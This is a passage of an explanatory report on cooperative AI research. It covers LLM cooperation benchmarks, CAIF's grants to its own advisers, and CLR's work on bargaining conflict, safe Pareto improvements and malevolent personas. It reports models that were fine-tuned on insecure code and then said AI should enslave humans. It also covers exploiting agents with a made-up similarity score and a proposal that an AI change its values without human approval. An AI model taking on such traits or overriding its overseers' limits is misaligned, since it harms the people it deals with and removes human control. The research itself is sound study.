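| Repetition | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple | Partners change each round, and players see a new partner's recent record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, extended | Players also see the records of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
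| Contracts | Players can agree to payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and all of them voted on which one to use. A good contract for the prisoner's dilemma transfers 2 points from a defector to the other player. A lone defector then gets 1 instead of 3 and its partner gets 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

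Contracts raised the average score but did not benefit the models equally. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored only 0.56 and was sometimes too generous. The near-perfect scores after selection also need careful interpretation, because selection had largely removed the models that handled a mechanism badly.

Repetition worked fairly well with a fixed partner, but cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues had proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four kinds of mechanism, so the results differed because the models used some mechanisms better than others. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for CAIF, Tewolde suggested that a contract states the new incentives openly, whereas a player has to interpret a partner's history. The models interpreted these histories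 poorly. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though a good reputation is worth less then.

### Telling language models how similar they are

In August 2026, the lab applied its similarity idea to language models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a figure, from 0% to 100%, for their similarity to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but stopped cooperating above that.

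The six models' behaviour makes sense if an agent treats the score as the chance, b, that the other player will make the same choice it does. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. An agent that switches to defection gets 1 if the other player switches too and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2b. Cooperating is therefore better if b is above ½.

This reasoning is more controversial than the 2022 result. There, a company that lowered its agent's threshold changed the number the other agent saw, so cheating had a downside. In the new experiment, the score is fixed before the agents choose, and defecting does not cause the other player to defect. An agent that considers only the effects of its own action will defect at any score, as GPT-5.4 mini did. Cooperation requires the agent to treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Philosophers call this evidential decision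 theory and disagree about whether it is rational.

The models also gave far too little weight to where the score came from. In one test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified such a score as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Someone could exploit agents like these by inventing a high score.

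When the researchers computed real scores, the results depended heavily on the questions they used. Scores based on moral dilemmas or personality tests led to about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, while scores based on a very hard knowledge exam led to almost none because the models' answers differed so much. Neither kind of test directly measures how a model will play the game.

### Should agents be like people?

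CAIF has hosted speakers on both sides of this argument. Four weeks after Conitzer's 2022 seminar, DeepMind's Joel Leibo spoke in the same series, *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, on measuring and training the social abilities and motives behind cooperation, according to the foundation's programme. In another seminar in the series that May, Gillian Hadfield, who now chairs the foundation, took human intelligence as her model and argued that its core is the ability to read a group's rules and help maintain them. Conitzer and DeepMind's Edward Hughes were the discussants.

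The two approaches can work together. Conitzer's slides cover methods that suit people and others that do not, and he has asked whether giving agents kind inclinations is a "genuine solution" or "wishful thinking". His doubt is reasonable where companies compete, since a company whose kind agent loses money has a reason to replace it. But DeepMind's researchers have a good reply, which is that the similarity game, like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has bad equilibria that agents may need shared habits to avoid.

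CoopEval does little to decide between them, because people also use contracts, mediators, reputations and repeated dealings. It shows that changing the rules can make self-interested agents cooperate, which both sides could accept. The poor results for reputation arguably favour DeepMind's approach. Tewolde suggested that the models may have struggled because they had no way to agree on a social norm for judging each other's records, and DeepMind's researchers expect agents to learn norms in populations.

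A better test would vary both the agents' training and their access to each other's code. Some agents would first train among many others, as in DeepMind's Melting Pot, and some would not. In half of the games, the agents would be able to read each other's code and instructions. All the agents would then meet unfamiliar ones, including some that try to exploit them. If agents without the group training cooperated safely once they could read each other's code, that would support Conitzer. If only agents with the training did so, DeepMind's researchers would have the stronger case. Tewolde and colleagues left games in which agents read each other's code to future work.

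### Grants to CAIF's own advisers

CAIF lists Conitzer, Foerster and Natasha Jaques as advisers, and it has funded all three. Besides the $500,000 for FOCAL, CAIF reports a grant of £166,370 for Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt at Oxford from 2021 to 2023, which paid for Schroeder de Witt to join Foerster's new lab. Jaques and Sergey Levine of Berkeley received $450,000 for 2023 to 2025 to study how language models cooperate and negotiate. At rough exchange rates, these three grants make up over a third of the total of about $3.1 million for the twelve grants CAIF lists up to December 2024.

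It is unclear whether any of the three was already an adviser when CAIF approved the money. Conitzer's grant began in 2021, and his biography for the January 2022 seminar describes him as having "recently joined" CAIF as an adviser, so either could have come first. CAIF's website gives no start dates for Foerster or Jaques. If they became advisers afterwards, the grants raise much less concern, since funders often seek advice from researchers whose work they already know.

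CAIF allows its advisers to apply for grants. In its call for *Research Grants 2025*, it promised to manage conflicts of interest under its policies and wrote that external reviewers would "play an important role" in assessing such applications. That call came after all three grants, though CAIF may have followed the same practice earlier. The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* page lists a policy on conflicting interests and another on trustees' conflicts, but does not reproduce either. CAIF made the grants to Conitzer and Foerster before it registered as a charity.

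Because the field is so small, a ban on funding advisers would force CAIF to turn away some of the strongest applicants or take advice from people who know the subject less well. External review is a sensible compromise, but it is also weaker in a small field, because a qualified reviewer may well have worked with the applicant. Conitzer and Foerster, for example, wrote the similarity paper together while CAIF was funding both of their labs.

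## The Center on Long-Term Risk: preventing conflict between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) focuses on what happens when powerful AI agents fail to agree, whereas DeepMind's researchers and Conitzer mostly study how agents can benefit from cooperating. Agents that fail to agree might fight, or one might threaten terrible harm and carry out the threat. CLR thinks a few such disasters could outweigh the gains from a great many successful deals, so it considers preventing them more important than making agents better at cooperating in general.

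### Why conflict comes first

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out a research agenda for CLR on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton argued that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. Intelligence alone does not prevent such failures. He drew on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that even rational states go to war when they can't trust each other to honour a settlement, or when each has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate.

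AI may also change how agents make commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both do it, they crash. Clifton worried that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might likewise rush to commit to threats before others do.

The same abilities could also help prevent conflict. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, each would lose 30 by going to war, and the first country has a 60% chance of winning. The expected value of fighting is 30 for the first country (60 − 30) and 10 for the second (40 − 30), so each would rather fight than surrender and get nothing. If both trusted a simulation of the war, they could give the territory to whichever country won the simulation. Their chances would be the same but they would avoid the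 losses of war, so their expected payoffs would rise to 60 and 40.

The worst cases are especially important to CLR because it holds, according to its *About us* page, that happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. In a post about its work on multi-agent systems, CLR ranked suffering that agents cause deliberately among the largest s-risks. Threats are one way this could happen, because a threat works best when it involves what the target most wants to avoid, which may be suffering if the target is compassionate.

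The argument depends on several powerful AI systems existing at once, because a single dominant system would have no rival system to fight. Clifton doubted, however, that the comparison between the two scenarios was so simple. Someone who gives suffering no special weight might also put other dangers first, such as an AI that escapes human control. But few people would want a war between AI systems, so CLR can work with groups that do not share its ethics.

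### Ties since the founding

By March 2022, Clifton was both a research analyst at CAIF and a researcher at CLR. He later became CLR's executive director and stepped down in January 2025. He is now a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures and a trustee of both charities.

Macroscopic Ventures also funds both. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Transparency* page lists it as an institutional donor, along with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. Jonas Vollmer, who co-founded both CLR and Macroscopic, still advises CLR.

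In 2025 CAIF also made a grant to Mia Taylor at CLR, listed as £74,344 for 2025 to 2026, for research on how AI agents acquire goals such as spite. CAIF's trustees had to approve a grant of that size. Clifton joined them in June 2025, and the grant was on CAIF's website by late July. It is unclear whether the board approved it before or after he arrived, or whether he took part in the decision. Taylor was CLR's research director for part of 2025, left the staff that August and is now one of its trustees.

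CAIF and CLR are separate charities with different stated aims. CAIF wants to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". CLR's main ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering, and cooperation between AI systems is a means to that end. Researchers at the two charities often work with each other and with DeepMind and FOCAL. Clifton is the third author of CAIF's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), and its many other authors include DeepMind's Leibo and Hughes and Carnegie Mellon's Conitzer and Oesterheld.

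### When both agents want to be fair

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), an early joint paper, studied agents that both want a fair deal but define fairness differently. It gives one of the best reasons to think that a willingness to cooperate is not enough. Clifton and Allan Dafoe were co-authors, and Dafoe was by then at DeepMind and a trustee of CAIF.

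In their main example, two players each choose a concert, and a concert is worth nothing to either of them unless both attend it.

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If fairness means the highest total, they should choose Bach, which gives 5 points in total, compared with 4 for Stravinsky. If it means giving the most to whoever gets least, they should choose Stravinsky, where that player gets 2 instead of 1. The mathematician John Nash proposed a third rule, which is to maximise the product of the two payoffs. That favours tossing a coin, because the average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4.

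All three rules are impartial. But if one developer trains its agent to maximise the total and the other trains its agent to help whoever gets least, the first agent goes to Bach, the second goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. Neither has tried to take advantage of the other. This problem does not come up in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is the obvious fair outcome.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in two social dilemmas and two bargaining games like this one, then paired them with agents from separate training runs. In the social dilemmas, the agents typically still cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with new partners that had learned the same idea of fairness and much worse with those that had learned a different one.

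They tried to fix this by giving an agent several acceptable rules. When it noticed its partner following a different fair rule, it picked again at random from its own set instead of punishing the partner. Coordination then failed only if the two agents had no rule in common.

An agent flexible enough to accept both rules ends up following the only rule that a stubborn partner accepts, so each developer has a reason to make its agent stubborn. If both do so and choose different rules, the agents again get nothing. The experiments were small and gave each agent full knowledge of the other's rewards. Real developers could also agree on a rule in advance, but they would have to bargain over which one, and each would prefer the rule that favoured its own side.

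### An agreement that does not need a fair split

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how delegates bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever the delegates would otherwise have done, so it avoids the question of what is fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each country lets a representative decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

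| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both representatives will raise one. That leaves the four cells at the top left. If both then demand the desert, they fight and each country gets −3. The improvement works like this:

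1. The two countries publicly tell their representatives not to raise armies.
2. They also tell them to treat a clash of demands without armies as if it cost each side 3, as war would, and could pay them accordingly.
3. The representatives now face the same four pairs of numbers as before, so they should make the same choices: whoever would have demanded the desert with an army now demands it without one.
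4. If both make demands, each country really gets 1 instead of −3. Every other combination gives the same result as before.

Each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one. Otherwise one country could secretly prepare an army and get 5 while the other got −5.

The countries don't need to know how likely war was. Suppose each representative would have made a demand a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium of the game. War would then happen one time in sixteen, and each country would get 0.75 on average, compared with 1 under the new instructions. If the representatives would never have clashed, the new instructions don't change what the countries get.

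The guarantee depends on representatives never choosing an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and on their playing two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt, since a representative who knows that nobody will really die in a clash might behave more boldly. Paying representatives by the numbers in their instructions is meant to prevent that.

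Later work has tried to apply the idea in more situations. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that the other side can check by observing what happened, such as a promise not to use certain options. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, November 2026) also lets the players pay each other.

Their example is a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first 8 and the second nothing, so the second would never choose it unprompted. The drivers agree to play the game on paper first and then act on the result. If the first dares on paper and the second swerves, the second then concedes and the first transfers 3 points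 to the second, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. Similar arrangements raise each driver's payoff from −9 to −2 if they crash on paper, and from 3 to 4 if both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the paper game has the same structure as the original. In tests on randomly generated games, using payments produced larger and more frequent improvements than earlier methods did.

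Nathaniel Sauerberg, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, presented this line of research at a CAIF seminar on 26 March 2026. He had been a summer fellow at CLR in 2022 and a visiting scholar at FOCAL, according to CAIF's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). CLR promotes the idea, and FOCAL's researchers developed the mathematics.

### Taking the idea to AI companies

CLR wants AI companies to keep this option open for their future systems. Anthony DiGiovanni leads the work and published a plan for it, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, in April 2026. He expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without being told to, but he thinks that earlier systems or the people running them might rule SPIs out by mistake.

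One of DiGiovanni's examples concerns surrogate goals. An agent could design its successor to care about something new and otherwise unimportant, slightly more than about the agent's real goal. Someone who wanted to extort the successor would then threaten the new goal, and carrying out the threat would do little real harm. A developer's ban on its AI changing its values without human approval might block this, for example if a war had left no humans to ask. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult people, and thinks it would add minimal risk. That may be optimistic, because the ban is easier to enforce if the AI cannot decide for itself when an exception applies.

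His other requests are easier to meet. CLR is testing whether current models recommend hasty, irreversible commitments, and it may ask companies to include good material on SPIs in training data. CLR discussed its proposals with outsiders at a workshop in February 2026, and the outsiders advised more work on the underlying concepts and on testing models for unambiguously bad behaviour, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

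The Center on Long-Term Risk also warned that such efforts could backfire. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it reported studying when attempts to promote SPIs "might actually undermine SPIs". DiGiovanni's plan explains one way this could happen. An agent that expects conflict to do little damage has less reason to moderate its demands, much as insurance can make people careless. It might demand 60% of a disputed resource instead of the 50% it would have demanded without that protection. The other side could foresee this and refuse to take part, in which case the two would face a real conflict with higher demands than before.

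The parties may also disagree about which improvement to use, and they would then face the bargaining problem again. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that submit programs to bargain for them. If the programs clash, they "renegotiate" to an outcome that is better for both. In an example from DiGiovanni's plan, one program demands half the control over a future AI, and the other demands 80% and would set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both keep their demands, but if they clash, they fight without the device.

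DiGiovanni and his co-authors found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. One condition is that agents can verify how the others' programs would have responded to different commitments, which may be hard with real AI systems. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it invites exploitation. Because such basic questions are still open, CLR is sensible to ask companies only to avoid closing off the option of using SPIs, and not yet to build them into their systems.

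### The dispute over differential progress

CLR's concern about abilities that can serve conflict as well as cooperation has also shaped CAIF's policy. CAIF's founding paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, had already warned that cooperative skill can be hard to separate from coercion. In March 2022, Clifton and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London who was also affiliated with CLR, took this further in a CAIF seminar, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*. They argued that CAIF should concentrate on skills that reliably raise everyone's welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use".

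Binding commitments can make both promises and threats believable. In the earlier example of the shared network, company A could commit its agent to limit its traffic if B's agent does the same. It could also commit its agent to flood the network unless B gives A 4 points. If B would lose 5 points from the flooding, it does better to give up the 4.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) adopted the principle of differential progress, which favours abilities that raise welfare "in a wide range of environments", and refers to the seminar when explaining it. Clifton worked for CAIF when he proposed the principle, so the idea came from inside the foundation as well as from CLR.

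It is hard to apply because whether an ability raises welfare depends on who has it and whom they meet, so the answer can change with the environments used in a test. The Cooperative AI Foundation would like to fund research on to what extent beneficial abilities can be developed ahead of harmful ones. It has also given Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to work out how to measure AI systems' ability to coerce.

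A CAIF staff member argued in *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner* that others are already developing the dangerous abilities, so cooperative AI researchers should study these abilities as they emerge and try to steer them. This is a fair answer to the charge that the field creates new dangers, but it makes CAIF's value depend almost entirely on whether researchers can steer them.

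It may be easier to tell good uses of an ability from bad ones than to tell good abilities from bad ones. Clifton's agenda draws a comparison with the law, under which courts enforce contracts but someone who makes a threat usually can't arrange to be locked up if they fail to carry it out. Society supports the first kind of commitment but not the second, although both need the same ability. Designers of systems for AI agents could make a similar distinction. SPIs also do fairly well by this standard, since they aim to make conflict less harmful without changing either side's demands.

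### The turn to malicious personas

Since 2025, CLR has moved much of its effort from bargaining theory to the character of language models. It announced in its *2025 Plans* that most of its research would be experiments on these models, partly to build a reputation among AI companies and safety researchers. The experiments concern "personas", bundles of traits that a model tends to show together. In 2026, CLR narrowed its focus to malevolent personas. In announcing that year's summer fellowship, it named spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as traits that could give an AI a motive to cause suffering.

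The best-known result came from a collaboration with Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others. Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page also lists work on a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which researchers instruct a model to show the unwanted trait during training and remove the instruction afterwards. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model instructed to speak Spanish during training later answered in English but still used capitals.

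This work matters for bargaining because spite can defeat the remedies described above. Suppose that in the desert game, each side values its own payoff minus 0.7 times the other's. Giving in to a demand is then worth −1.4 (0 − 0.7 × 2), while war is worth −0.9 (−3 + 0.7 × 3), so each side would rather fight than yield. An SPI still helps at this level, because a clash without armies is worth 0.3. If the weight rises above 1, however, both sides prefer the war to the harmless clash, so neither has a reason to agree to the SPI.

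CLR has studied one way that spite might arise. In a constant-sum game such as chess, anything that hurts the opponent helps the player by the same amount. Training on such games therefore rewards an agent equally for wanting to win and for wanting the other side to lose. An agent that has learned the second goal might keep it in situations where both sides could gain. In late 2025, CLR reported that it had investigated this possibility with funding from CAIF and the Foresight Institute but had not yet published the work. Its list of research outputs in December 2026 still did not include the study. Taylor's departure may have delayed it. Even a finding that the training does not cause spite would be useful, because developers could then use competitive games with less worry.

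The new focus has left few people working on SPIs. Of the eight summer fellows in 2026, six worked on personas and one on SPIs, with Sauerberg as an outside mentor. CLR said its progress on SPIs was "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity", and in August it ran a four-week online course to find more researchers.
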